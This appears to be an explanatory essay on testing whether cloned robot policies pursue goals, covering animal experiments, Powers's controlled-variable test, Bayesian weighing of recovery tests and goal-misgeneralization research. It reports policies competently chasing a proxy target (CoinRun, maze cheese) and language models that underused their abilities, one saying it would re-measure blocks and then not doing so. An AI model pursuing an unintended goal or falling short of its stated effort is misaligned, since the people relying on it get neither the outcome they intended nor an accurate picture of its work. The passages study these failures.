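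In *The Sphex Story*, Fred Keijzer (2013) traced the wasp anecdote to observations that the naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre published in 1879. Fabre had moved one wasp's cricket about 40 times, and each time the wasp inspected its burrow again. But he also found wasps that dragged the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions, and Keijzer found that later studies gave similarly mixed results, so endless repetition isn't the rule. Repeating the inspection a few times could even be sensible, because a moved cricket may be a sign that something is wrong.

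### The rat that no longer wants its food

Psychologists have a more direct test of whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome. In this test, called outcome devaluation, they make the outcome unattractive and see whether the animal stops.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*, used it on rats with two kinds of food.

1. Each rat learned to press a lever for one kind of food and received the other kind without having to do anything.
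2. With no pressing involved, some rats became ill from an injection after eating the food they had worked for. Others became ill after eating the free food. The rats learned to avoid whichever food had preceded the illness.
3. All the rats could then press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced any food.

The rats that had come to dislike the food they had worked for pressed less than the others. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone cannot explain the difference. The lever delivered nothing during the final test, so the rats could not have learned then that pressing led to something unpleasant. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with their new dislike of the food.

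In *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams (1982) found that rats that had learned to avoid the food pressed the lever less than rats that still liked it after 100 rewarded presses, but about as much after 500. Psychologists call the pressing seen after 500 a habit, meaning that the lever and its surroundings trigger it whether or not the animal still wants the food.

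A recovery test can't detect such a habit because it changes the rat's situation but not the value of the food. If an experimenter carries an overtrained rat to the far side of the cage, it may well walk back and press the lever, as would a rat that presses to get food. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of rats with the habit and 90% of rats that want the food return to the lever. An observer who starts at even odds will still be at even odds after seeing a return, and repeating the test won't change that. Now suppose that after devaluation, 80% of the first group and 10% of the second keep pressing. A rat that keeps pressing then has a probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%, of acting from habit.

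Cloned policies may be especially prone to something like habit. If the expert wanted to charge in every recorded run, the recordings don't show what it would do if it didn't want to charge. Suppose the charger develops a fault and starts to drain batteries. Clone B will still return to the middle lane and drive to the charger. Clone C will also drive to the charger, even if somebody has told it about the fault, because it computes a route to wherever it sees the charger. This is evidence against C having the goal of charging, but not against it having the goal of reaching the charger, since its behavior still depends on where the charger is.

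A clone could also pass a devaluation test by rote. If the recordings included runs in which the expert stayed away from the charger while a warning light was on, a clone could learn the rule "if the light is on, keep away". The rats in the 1981 experiment had no such rule, because they had never pressed the lever while disliking the food. During the test, they had to combine what they had learned about the lever with their dislike of the food for the first time.

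## Which goal a recovery points to

A clone that steers back after a push may be pursuing the expert's goal, or another goal that requires the same movements. In the corridor, clones B and C both return to the middle lane. B follows a stored rule to get back to the expert's path, while C returns because the middle lane is on its route to the charger.

### The expert's path and the expert's target

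An observer can test whether a robot's goal is the path or the target by changing the target. Suppose someone pushes each robot into the left lane and then leaves the charger where it is, moves it to the end of the left lane, or replaces it with one that spans all three lanes. Assume C changes lanes only when its route requires it.

| Clone | Charger in the middle lane | Charger in the left lane | Charger across all lanes |
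|---|---|---|---|
| A | Drives straight on | Drives straight on | Drives straight on |
| B | Moves to the middle | Moves to the middle | Moves to the middle |
| C | Moves to the middle | Drives straight on | Drives straight on |
| D | Drives straight on | Steers left into the wall | Drives straight on |

When the charger is in the left lane, B leaves that lane to rejoin the expert's path and misses the charger, while C stays off the path and reaches it. When the charger is wide, C can reach it from any lane and does not need to return to the middle. An evaluator who counted only returns to the recorded path would mark C as failing in both cases.

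C acts like B in the first column and like A in the other two, so no single column identifies it. Unlike A and B, C corrects a push only when the push has taken it off course for the charger.

The expert's own goal may be just as unclear. Perhaps the expert kept to the middle lane because other robots use the side lanes. If so, B's habit of returning preserves something the expert cared about, and C's shortcut does not. The recordings fit both accounts of the expert.

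### Scheffler's cat and the bowl of cream

The same problem arises with animals. In an example from Israel Scheffler, a cat crouches at a mousehole, but no mouse comes. The crouching fits the hypothesis that the cat is waiting for a mouse, but it also fits the hypothesis that the cat is waiting for a bird. According to Tugby, Scheffler called this the "difficulty of multiple goals".

A crouching cat's readiness to pursue a mouse if one appeared doesn't show that it is crouching to catch a mouse. The cat would pursue a bowl of cream just as persistently, so the same reasoning would imply that it is crouching to get cream.

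Tugby compares this with cases that philosophers of dispositions call mimicry. In an example from David Lewis, a styrofoam dish has no disposition to break when struck, but it would break anyway because someone nearby hates the noise so much that they would tear the dish apart. Tugby suggests that Douglas Ehring's bird of prey may be a mimic too, because it behaves as if its goal were only to wound.

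A skeptic can use the cat example to object to the test of moving the charger. C follows the charger to the left lane, but perhaps C was only keeping to the middle lane until then, and made the charger its goal when it saw the charger in an unusual place, as the cat would with the cream.

The best behavioral reply is to disturb what the system is already doing instead of offering it something new. A system corrects disturbances that affect what it is controlling and ignores the rest. If somebody puts a box between the cat and the mousehole, a cat that is watching the hole will move until it can see the hole again. If the box instead blocks its view of the kitchen, where the cream comes from, the cat will probably stay where it is. These responses are evidence about the cat's current crouching, and neither requires a mouse or cream to appear. But they don't show whether the cat is waiting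 for a mouse or for anything small that might come out of the hole.

### Powers's test for the controlled variable

In a demonstration from *Do it yourself* (Runkel, 2003), two people each hold one end of a pair of rubber bands knotted together, and one of them tries to keep the knot over a dot. This person pulls back when the other pulls back and circles left when the other circles left, so an onlooker could easily mistake controlling the knot's position for copying the other person. If the bands differed in stiffness, however, the person controlling the knot would have to move more or less than the other person to keep it over the dot. An imitator would still move the same distance as the other person, and the knot would drift off the dot.

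In *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior*, Powers, Clark and McFarland (1960) proposed finding what a system controls by pushing on many variables and seeing which ones it holds constant. The pushes must be weak enough for the system to oppose. Powers (1979) set out the method in nine steps in *The Nature of Robots*.

1. Choose a variable that the system might be controlling.
2. Disturb it by various amounts and in various directions.
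3. Predict the effect of each disturbance if nothing opposes it.
4. Measure the actual effect.
5. If the actual effect is about as large as predicted, stop, because there is no sign of control.
6. If it is much smaller, find out what is opposing the disturbance and whether the opposition is systematic.
7. Look for the means by which the system senses the variable. If there is none, stop.
8. Block that sense. If the system still holds the variable steady, this was the wrong sensor.
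9. If the variable passes every step, the system is controlling it, and the value at which the system holds it is the reference level.

Powers imagines a statue that resists being tipped. Motors tilt its base against each push, and a photocell stands nearby. When the experimenter covers the photocell, some floodlights come on but the statue still resists, so the photocell isn't what keeps it upright. The statue tips when the experimenter disconnects four gauges in the base, which register where its weight presses down. The experimenter had been thinking about how upright the statue looked, while the system was sensing a related quantity, the distribution of weight on the base.

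At step 7, the test excludes the marble in the bowl, because nothing senses the marble's position, but it doesn't exclude B. A push to the side has no lasting effect on B's lane, B's steering opposes the push, and B must register its lane to apply its rule. The test therefore shows that B controls its lane, even if one thinks a goal requires more than that.

As long as the charger stays at the end of the middle lane, "distance from the middle lane" and "sideways distance from the charger" are always equal, so B and C both pass the first six steps for both variables. Step 8 can distinguish B from C even if nobody moves the charger. If the observer hides the charger behind a screen, B still returns to the middle, but C has nothing to steer toward unless it remembers where the charger was.

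#### Three cursors and one handle

Powers also described an experiment that readers could run on a home computer. A person holds a handle and watches three cursors drift left and right across a screen. The position of each cursor depends on the handle, H, and on its own invisible disturbance, D:

C1 = D1 + H

C2 = D2 − H

C3 = D3 + H

The person picks one cursor and holds it still for about a minute. The person can also control a relation between cursors, such as keeping cursors 1 and 2 level. Suppose at some moment D1 is 5, D2 is 3 and D3 is −2.

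| What the person is controlling | H | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor 1, at zero | −5 | 0 | 8 | −7 |
| Cursor 3, at zero | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Cursors 1 and 2, level | −1 | 4 | 4 | −3 |

The same disturbances require a different handle position in each row, so the person's response shows which variable matters. Nobody could keep cursors 1 and 3 level, because the handle moves them by the same amount in the same direction, so the gap between them stays at 7.

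Powers reports that the handle's position typically correlated at about 0.995 with the disturbance to the chosen cursor, but only at about 0.1 with that cursor's position. An observer looking for what drives the handle would probably dismiss the cursor the person was watching, because it hardly moves. An observer could make the same mistake with a cloned policy, because the variable the policy controls best will vary least in its recorded runs.

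*Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) describes an earlier version with four cursors, in which a person could control at least 16 things with one handle, including whether three cursors formed a straight line. To find which one the person was controlling, Powers calculated how much each candidate should vary given the observed handle movements and disturbances, and compared this with how much it did vary. On long runs the two figures were close for uncontrolled cursors, while the controlled cursor varied far less than expected. Covering that cursor with a cardboard strip ended control, but covering the others made no difference.

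In another of these experiments, Powers changed how strongly the handle moved the cursor at different positions. Most people didn't notice and held the cursor as steadily as before, although their hands now moved differently. A policy that had copied the old hand movements would have failed. The people varied their actions as needed to keep the cursor's position constant.

This works only if the disturbances are independent. If D1 and D3 were always equal, cursors 1 and 3 would always be in the same position, and nobody could tell from the handle which one the person was controlling. Similarly, if the charger hasn't moved, nobody can tell from a recovery whether the goal is the charger or the middle lane.

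The test also covers only the variables that an observer thinks of trying. Powers and colleagues add that an observer can correctly describe the same behavior at several levels. For instance, a person may be holding a cursor still in order to follow the experimenter's instructions. Disturbing the cursor reveals the aim of holding it still, but the experimenter would have to change the instructions to learn whether the person aims to follow them.

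### Corrections in human movement

People who repeat a movement reach the goal reliably, although the details differ each time. In *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, Todorov and Jordan explain this by arguing that the best way to control a noisy body is to correct only the deviations that interfere with the task. Correcting a harmless deviation takes effort, and it can make the movement less accurate because the noise in muscle commands grows with their size.

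They state the principle in terms of v(x), the lowest total cost that a controller can expect from state x until the end of the movement. The cost includes both failure at the task and effort. A deviation Δx is redundant if

v(x + Δx) = v(x)

A deviation is redundant if the controller's expected performance is the same from the new state as from the old one. Todorov and Jordan show that, for small deviations in a broad class of systems, the best controller does not correct redundant deviations. It resists deviations that worsen its expected performance and amplifies those that improve it.

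They illustrate this with a simulation of two points that start 20 cm apart and have to stop at the same place, which can be anywhere. If both points drift 2 cm to the right, the distance between them is unchanged and there is nothing to correct. If only one drifts, the gap changes and the controller has to correct it. Over many runs, the points always stopped close together, but where they stopped varied a great deal.

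Todorov and Jordan then changed the task so that the midpoint between the two points had to end at zero. Now the points could drift in opposite directions without harm, but drift in the same direction needed correcting, and the pattern of variation changed to match. The controller moved the same two points in both tasks, so an observer could have worked out which task it was performing from the deviations it left uncorrected.

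In another simulation, a point had to pass through two intermediate targets to reach a third. Its path varied least at the intermediate targets, and shrinking one of them reduced the variation there. Todorov and Jordan write that the results of an experiment in their companion paper, *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002), closely matched this prediction.

Pushes allow a more direct test than natural variation. If a person reaches for a small dot, a sideways push will make the hand miss unless the person corrects it. If the target is a wide bar, the same push may only send the hand toward another part of the bar. Nashed, Crevecoeur and Scott reported in 2012 that the shape of the target changed which pushes people corrected.

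Rewards can have a similar effect. In *Rapid Visuomotor Responses Reflect Value-Based Decisions*, people guided a cursor that suddenly jumped, and either the center target or the outer ones carried the larger reward. On average, people's corrections began to differ according to the reward 163 milliseconds after the jump. The researchers are cautious about the exact timing, but they place the effect well before any voluntary response. The correction therefore depended on the possible reward as well as the jump.

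A controller could plan one ideal path and correct every departure from it, as B does. Todorov and Jordan argue that this is generally a worse way to achieve the goal, because the controller spends effort on details that don't matter. They prove that giving more weight to extra requirements, such as staying on a planned path, worsens expected performance on the original task or at best leaves it unchanged.

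A system may leave a deviation uncorrected just because it can't correct it. Clone A corrects no pushes, even those that make it miss the charger. To count as selective, a clone must correct a push when it matters and leave the same push alone when it doesn't. Clone C stops correcting the push when somebody swaps the ordinary charger for the wide one, so it meets this condition.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong target

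Some trained policies keep their skills in unfamiliar situations but use them to reach a target that nobody intended, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the trained policy often ignored it and ran on to the end, still avoiding the obstacles.

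That policy learned from rewards, but a clone could easily acquire the same behavior. If an expert always collects the coin at the end of the level, recordings of its play don't show whether it is trying to get the coin or reach the end. A clone with either goal would pass a recovery test that pushed the character off course but left the coin in its usual place.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formally describes the situations in which such a difference can show. In its example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner. The paper calls each maze layout a level and classifies levels as follows.

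- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal.
- A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible score on the true goal by more than C.

A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, because going to the corner also reaches the cheese. A maze with the cheese in the opposite corner is distinguishing. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share when people use the policy. Scores range from 0 to 1, and C is a lower bound on the score that pursuing the proxy goal loses in each distinguishing level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training stops at some policy within ε of the best average score, and α is no greater than ε, that policy may pursue the proxy goal perfectly and lose more than βC in use.

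For example, suppose 1% of the training mazes are distinguishing, a corner-seeking mouse loses more than 0.8 in each of them, and training accepts any policy within 0.02 of the best. The corner-seeking mouse loses at most 0.01 on average in training, so training may accept it. If 90% of the mazes it meets later are distinguishing, it loses more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 on average. The theorem shows that this can happen but doesn't give its probability.

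Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible score in a level and the policy's score. An adversary searches for the levels where regret is highest, and they train the policy to make that highest regret as small as possible. A corner-seeking mouse has high regret in mazes where the cheese is not in the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing those mazes until the mouse goes for the cheese.

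They prove that a policy within ε of the best on this measure loses at most ε in use, whatever mixture of the available levels it meets. The proof assumes the policy can tell which level it is in and that the adversary always finds the worst case. Training must also be able to use the distinguishing levels and reward the true goal correctly there. In grid-world experiments, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels led to goal misgeneralization. Existing regret-based methods made it less frequent but did not eliminate it.

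Behavioral cloning has no equivalent of that reward signal. An adversary could find a level where the clone's actions look doubtful, but an expert would still have to supply the correct actions there, as in DAgger.

### When a displaced state tests for a particular goal

The classification of levels concerns what training can correct, but an observer can sometimes tell two goals apart even on a non-distinguishing level. Suppose the cheese lies partway along the only route to the corner. A mouse that heads for the corner runs over the cheese, so it loses nothing on the true goal and training would not discourage it. The level is therefore non-distinguishing, yet an observer who sees a mouse stop at the cheese can tell that it was not trying to reach the corner.

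A displaced state can help an observer distinguish between two goals only if the best actions for those goals differ there. Let S(G) be the set of ways to continue from that state that would serve goal G best, given what the clone can perceive and do, and let S(H) be the same set for a rival goal H. If the two sets are identical, nothing the clone does can favor one goal over the other. If they have no members in common, any continuation that is best for G counts against H. If they overlap only partly, whether the recovery favors one goal depends on which continuation the clone takes.

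In the ordinary corridor, the recoveries that fit the two goals partly overlap. A robot in the left lane can reach the charger by returning to the middle at once or by waiting until the second-to-last step. A robot whose goal is to stay on the expert's path has to return at once. An immediate return therefore fits both goals, but a late return that still reaches the charger is evidence against the goal of staying on the path.

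When the charger is moved to the end of the left lane, the two goals lead to different actions, but how soon depends on the robot's position. After a push into the right lane, B and C both move to the middle, and at the next step C continues left while B drives forward. In the left lane they act differently immediately, as they would in the middle lane without a push. Moving the charger is therefore enough to distinguish the two goals, and the push also tests whether the robot can get back on course for the one it has.

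More recoveries won't help an observer tell two goals apart if both goals lead to the same place from the states tested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cheese is in the corner and the observer starts with equal odds that a mouse wants the cheese, wants the corner or wants neither. After a push, a mouse with either goal reaches the corner 90% of the time, and a mouse with neither reaches it 30% of the time. If the mouse reaches the corner, the probability of each goal rises from 33% to 43%. Further recoveries with the cheese in the corner would raise both probabilities equally.

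Suppose the observer now moves the cheese to the opposite corner and pushes the mouse again. A mouse that wants the cheese goes to it 90% of the time, and the other kinds of mouse go to it 10% of the time. If the mouse goes to the cheese, the probability that it wants the cheese rises from 43% to about 87%.

Even so, the trial can only distinguish between goals that would lead the mouse to different places. The mouse might be following the smell of cheese, which an observer could test by separating the smell from the cheese. Similarly, C might be heading for a green light on top of the charger, which an observer could test by moving the light. Outcome devaluation, the test that made food unattractive to rats, could help show whether C's goal is to charge or only to reach the charger.

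Another possible goal, especially important to consider for clones, is to do whatever the expert would do. This goal and the goal of reaching the charger lead to the same behavior wherever the expert would succeed, so the observer needs a state in which the expert would make a mistake. Suppose the charger has moved to the left lane and a screen hides it from the expert but not from the clone. The expert would drive straight on to the old location, and a clone whose goal is to match the expert should do the same. A clone whose goal is to reach the charger should turn left.

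McGregor and colleagues proved that an observer can construct a goal and beliefs to fit whatever C does, so the list of rival goals is endless. No displaced state can count against an attribution made this way, but the attribution doesn't predict where C will turn the next time the charger moves, whereas "it is trying to reach the charger" does.

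## How to design a recovery test and weigh its result

A failure to steer back is strong evidence that a clone lacks a goal only if clones with that goal would rarely fail the same test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clones with the goal of reaching the charger fail to return from an unseen lane 80% of the time, and clones without it fail 95% of the time. For an observer who starts at even odds, a failure raises the probability that the clone lacks the goal to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or 54%. Suppose instead that the observer already knows this clone can steer in that lane, and that clones with both the goal and the ability fail only 10% of the time. The same failure then raises the probability to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%.

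Bayes' rule puts this in terms of odds:

odds against the goal after the test = odds before × P(result | no goal) / P(result | goal)

The fraction at the end is called the likelihood ratio. The observer learns nothing if it is 1, and it is about 1.2 for the first failure and 9.5 for the second.

A success in the first test would be more informative than a failure. Clones with the goal return 20% of the time and clones without it 5%, so a return raises the probability of the goal from 50% to 80%.

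Repeating a weak test adds little evidence when the failures share a cause. A clone that never learned what steering does in the side lane will fail ten times out of ten for that same reason, so the later failures add almost no evidence. If the ten failures were independent, each with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, they would raise the probability that the clone lacks the goal to 85%.

To see how ability affects the result, suppose that a clone that lacks the goal or the ability to steer in the side lane gets back by luck 5% of the time.

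| Share of clones with the goal that can steer in the side lane | Failure rate of clones with the goal | Probability of no goal after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 50% |
| 18% | 80% | 54% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 64% |
| 90% | 18.5% | 84% |
| 100% | 10% | 90% |

The table is based on the assumption that the ability to steer is equally common among clones with and without the goal. Otherwise, learning that a clone can steer would itself change the odds that it has the goal.

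### Controls

The tester should first run the expert from the same displaced state, because some states are harder to recover from than others. If the expert recovers only 30% of the time, a clone with the same goal and no greater skill will fail at least 70% of the time. A failure then raises the probability that the clone lacks the goal to at most 58%.

The tester also needs to check whether the clone can perceive and act in the unfamiliar state, using tasks other than returning to the target. The tester could check its steering by putting a box in its way, and check whether it detects which lane it is in by seeing if it obeys a sign that applies only to the left lane. Clone A never changes lanes, so it would fail the steering check, and its failure to return would be only weak evidence that it lacks a goal.

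Finally, the disturbances should differ from any in training. Suppose a clone has learned the expert's corrections for sideways pushes, and that such clones return from a push 90% of the time if they have the goal and 85% of the time if they don't. A return then raises the probability that the clone has the goal from 50% to only 51%.

### Comparing performance with ability

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* makes the check on ability part of its measure. The score is

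GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

A model that uses its abilities fully scores 1, and a model that does no better than chance scores 0.

The researchers tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. Each measurement of a block had a random error of about 10%, but the model could repeat it and average the results. There were four main tasks, each with three, four or five blocks.

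- **Information gathering:** measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them.
- **Cognitive effort:** given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as nearly equal as possible.
- **Planning and execution:** choose the two towers and also build them, while the simulator replaces 20% of actions with random ones and adds irrelevant Wikipedia text to 20% of its replies.
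- **Combination:** do the same without being told the heights.

To estimate a model's ability in the first task, the researchers gave it a separate test in which it only had to report the height of one block. They then simulated an agent that made errors of the same size as the model's and always chose the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. With four blocks, two chosen at random have a total height of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest have a total height of 17 cm on average. Suppose a model's measuring ability would let it average 16.8 cm, but its towers average 16.2 cm. Its score is then (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

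Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best. They seemed to fall slightly short on information gathering and on the combined task, but the gap was within the margin of error. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once.

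The score depended on more than performance. No model did the planning and execution task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because they built towers as well in that task as in a separate building test. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect in the building test but no better than the other models on the planning and execution task.

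Another task tested persistence directly. A model had to stack 15 blocks, but the tower fell partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Models that scored higher on the main tasks also tended to rebuild more, except for the Gemini models.

The researchers found that text length did not explain the drop in measuring. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, but they remained far below what its abilities allowed. The researchers acknowledge that training may also have given the models other aims, such as keeping answers short, which would compete with careful measuring. A model with a low score may therefore have had the assigned goal but given it less weight than something else.

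The method also assumes that a model tries harder in the short tests than in the full tasks. If it makes little effort in both, the researchers will underestimate its ability and its score will be too high. All eight models date from early 2025 or earlier. The researchers also tried reasoning models, but these often invented the simulator's replies, which made systematic testing difficult.

### What a test changes

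A push changes only where the clone is. Other tests change the target, the value of reaching it, or the effect of the clone's actions.

| What the tester changes | Example in the corridor | What the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| State | Push the robot into the left lane | Whether it gets back on course |
| Target | Move the charger to the left lane | Whether it follows the charger or the expert's path |
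| Value of the outcome | Give the charger a fault that drains batteries, and let the robot see this | Whether it wants to charge or only to reach the charger |
| Effect of actions | Swap left and right in the steering | Whether it chooses commands by what they now do |

Powers's test for a controlled variable mostly changes the state, while outcome devaluation changes the value of an outcome. A clone receives no reward, so a change in that value can affect it only through something it observes.

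*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal classification. It divides each step of a policy's interaction with its environment into five parts that could change: the starting state, what the policy observes, how its chosen action is carried out, what the action leads to, and the reward. It also distinguishes changes made between training and use from changes made while the policy is running. In its grid-world experiments, which of three learning algorithms coped best depended on the part that changed. The paper concludes that performing well under one change doesn't establish robustness to others, so a clone that recovers from pushes may still fail when its steering changes.

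*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent by this definition, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

In one of their examples, a mouse on the middle of three squares can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. A mouse that tries to go right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and one that tries to go left gets it with probability 0.30. If the mouse slipped three-quarters of the time, these probabilities would swap. A mouse that learns of this change and starts going left satisfies the definition.

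The mouse must be able to learn of the change before it settles on a policy. A thermostat can't do this. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches the cooler on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Similarly, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but they generally don't count the trained policy, because its weights no longer change.

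If somebody swapped left and right in the robot's steering, reinforcement learning would find the new commands through the reward, but behavioral cloning from the old recordings would produce the same clone as before. To get a different clone, the expert would have to notice the swap, drive differently and record new runs. The adaptation in cloning depends on the expert, so by this definition none of the four corridor clones is an agent on its own, not even clone C.

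A clone with fixed weights can still adapt during a run if it has a memory. For example, if the command "right" moves it left, it could use the opposite commands from then on. Its policy stays the same if we define a policy as a mapping from its whole history to an action, but changes if we define it as a mapping from its current position to an action.

After swapping the steering, the tester should let a clone make a few moves before judging it, since a person would also need a few to adjust. Even then, the clone could succeed by using a stored correction if its training data included runs with swapped steering.

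### Changes before and during a run

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, compares 22 changes made before a run, such as placing an object somewhere new, with 20 made during it, such as moving the object while the arm is reaching for it. The first kind mainly tests plasticity, and the second tests persistence.

The researchers tested 17 policies on eight tasks excluded from the benchmark's training data. In undisturbed runs, average success ranged from 63.8% to 98.5%. When the researchers made changes before the run, it ranged from 33.9% to 71.2%, and when they intervened during the run, it ranged from 35.3% to 81.8%. The interventions during the run lowered success by 26.5 percentage points on average.

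Success when a change is made before a run doesn't reliably predict success when it is made during the run, so neither test can replace the other. When the researchers moved the place where an object had to go, the policy LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of runs if they moved it beforehand and 29.2% if they moved it during the run. When they changed the camera, it succeeded in 6.3% of runs if the change came beforehand and 60.8% if it came during the run. Perhaps the normal view early in the run was enough to get the arm most of the way.

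In preliminary observations, some policies repeated the original grasp after the researchers removed the object. Zhou and colleagues had attributed similar behavior to rote memorization, but *LIBERO-Pro2.0* cautions that these observations don't establish that explanation. The researchers ran further experiments on five of the policies to investigate why they failed.

One experiment tested the policy OpenVLA-OFT with live camera images and with the image frozen at the last frame before the disturbance. After the object was moved, the policy succeeded in 5.4% of runs with live images and none with frozen ones. In undisturbed runs, live images improved its success rate by 51.5 percentage points, according to the benchmark's figures. OpenVLA-OFT therefore relies heavily on what it sees but makes little use of it once the object has moved.

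Another test compared letting the policy continue after a disturbance with three alternatives: pausing it, replaying the actions from an undisturbed run, or returning the arm to its earlier position. Replaying the actions lowered average success by 16.8 to 40.8 percentage points. This is evidence that the policies do more than replay a fixed movement, because replay wouldn't lower the success of a policy that only did that. Pausing raised average success by 18.9 to 28.1 points for four of the five policies but lowered OpenVLA-OFT's by 15.7. A pause doesn't give a policy a goal or a new skill, so a missing goal can't explain the failures that pausing prevented.

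Combined disturbances were much harder. π0.5 succeeded in 70.0% of runs with one change made before the run and 92.5% with another. If the two changes caused failures independently, about 65% of runs with both should succeed, but only 12.5% did. The other four policies succeeded in between 9.2% and 12.9% of runs with both changes. With eight tasks, a rate near one in eight might mean that only one task was still feasible. An expert's results with both changes would help show whether this was the case.

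Human reviewers checked whether recovery from the individual disturbances was feasible. Over six rounds, they watched 19,776 recorded runs and corrected or removed faulty cases. This is a weaker control than running an expert from the same states, because reviewers can judge that recovery is possible without measuring how often anyone would succeed.

The researchers also trained π0.5 further on eight tasks, with ten demonstrations for each and five kinds of disturbance. They then tested it on other tasks with the same kinds of disturbance. Average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. It rose from 19.8% to 96.3% when an obstacle was in the arm's path, but only from 8.1% to 20.8% when the camera was changed. The training carried over to new tasks, but this is weak evidence that the policy acquired a goal. The policy may have learned a general response to obstacles, and a tester would need a kind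 of disturbance that was absent from the training to find out.

### Goal-seeking and input-output explanations

An observer can also use Bayes' rule on a whole run, including the parts before and after a push. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate how probable a system's actions are under two kinds of explanation. A device explanation lists what the system does in response to each input. An agent explanation specifies a goal and assumes that the system usually acts to reach it. Starting from even odds, the probability that the system is an agent is

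P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / (P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device))

In their experiments, a triangle moves through a grid containing walls and four colored balloons. The device explanations may use only the triangle's last move and the type of cell in front of it. That gives 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 10^14 fixed rules. The agent explanations have only four possible goals, one for each balloon. Both kinds of explanation allow for occasional deviations.

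| What the triangle does | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | 300 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The inefficient route to a balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one. It is longer and passes through more situations, and the balloon was hard to reach, so a simple rule would probably not have got there. Similarly, a clone that wanders after a push but eventually reaches the charger may be better evidence of a goal than one that needs a single correction.

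The same reasoning shows why varied disturbances are better than repeated ones. Suppose a robot has three possible actions and always takes the right one. An agent explanation gives each right action a probability of 90%. A device explanation treats the three actions as equally likely in a new situation, then raises the probability of an action each time the robot takes it there. After five right actions in the same situation, the evidence favors the agent explanation by 12 to 1. After five in different situations, it favors the agent explanation by 143 to 1, because the robot's action in one situation doesn't change the device explanation's prediction for the next.

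These odds compare the agent explanation with a table that has a separate entry for each situation. Clone B's rule, "move to the middle", covers every lane and would do much better than the table. The result therefore depends on which device explanations the observer allows. Orseau and colleagues also consider allowing every rule that a computer can follow, with longer programs treated as less probable. One such program works out what would serve a goal and then does it, so the agent explanation can gain only a limited advantage, however long the observer watches.

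Orseau and colleagues consider a thermostat a borderline case, because its behavior can be described about as briefly by a rule as by a goal. AlphaGo's policy network, which proposes moves, suits a goal explanation even without search, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its weights.

The measure that MacDermott and colleagues derived from Dennett's account compares a goal only with random behavior, so clone A scores well on it in the middle lane. Comparing A with a device is a more demanding test, because the rule "drive forward" predicts A's actions at least as well as any goal does.

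Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to the method in *Agents and Devices*. First, if a system has only a few possible behaviors, such as a single choice between left and right, no explanation can be shorter than a plain description of what it does. Second, the method uses only the system's actual behavior, so it may classify something as an agent when it just happens to suit an outcome, like the rock in the pipe. Varied interventions reduce the second problem, because an accidental fit is unlikely to hold across many of them.

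### Evidence from inside the network

Karvonen used probes to read players' skill from a chess model's internal activity. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, train classifiers to detect goal-directedness. They define it as a likelihood ratio, the probability of getting a policy by optimizing for a reward divided by the probability of getting it by choosing at random. If a classifier trained on equal numbers of both kinds of policy gives a policy an 80% chance of being optimized, the policy's score is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Another version compares policies optimized for rewards in a few states with policies optimized for rewards in many, on the theory that rare rewards require looking further ahead.

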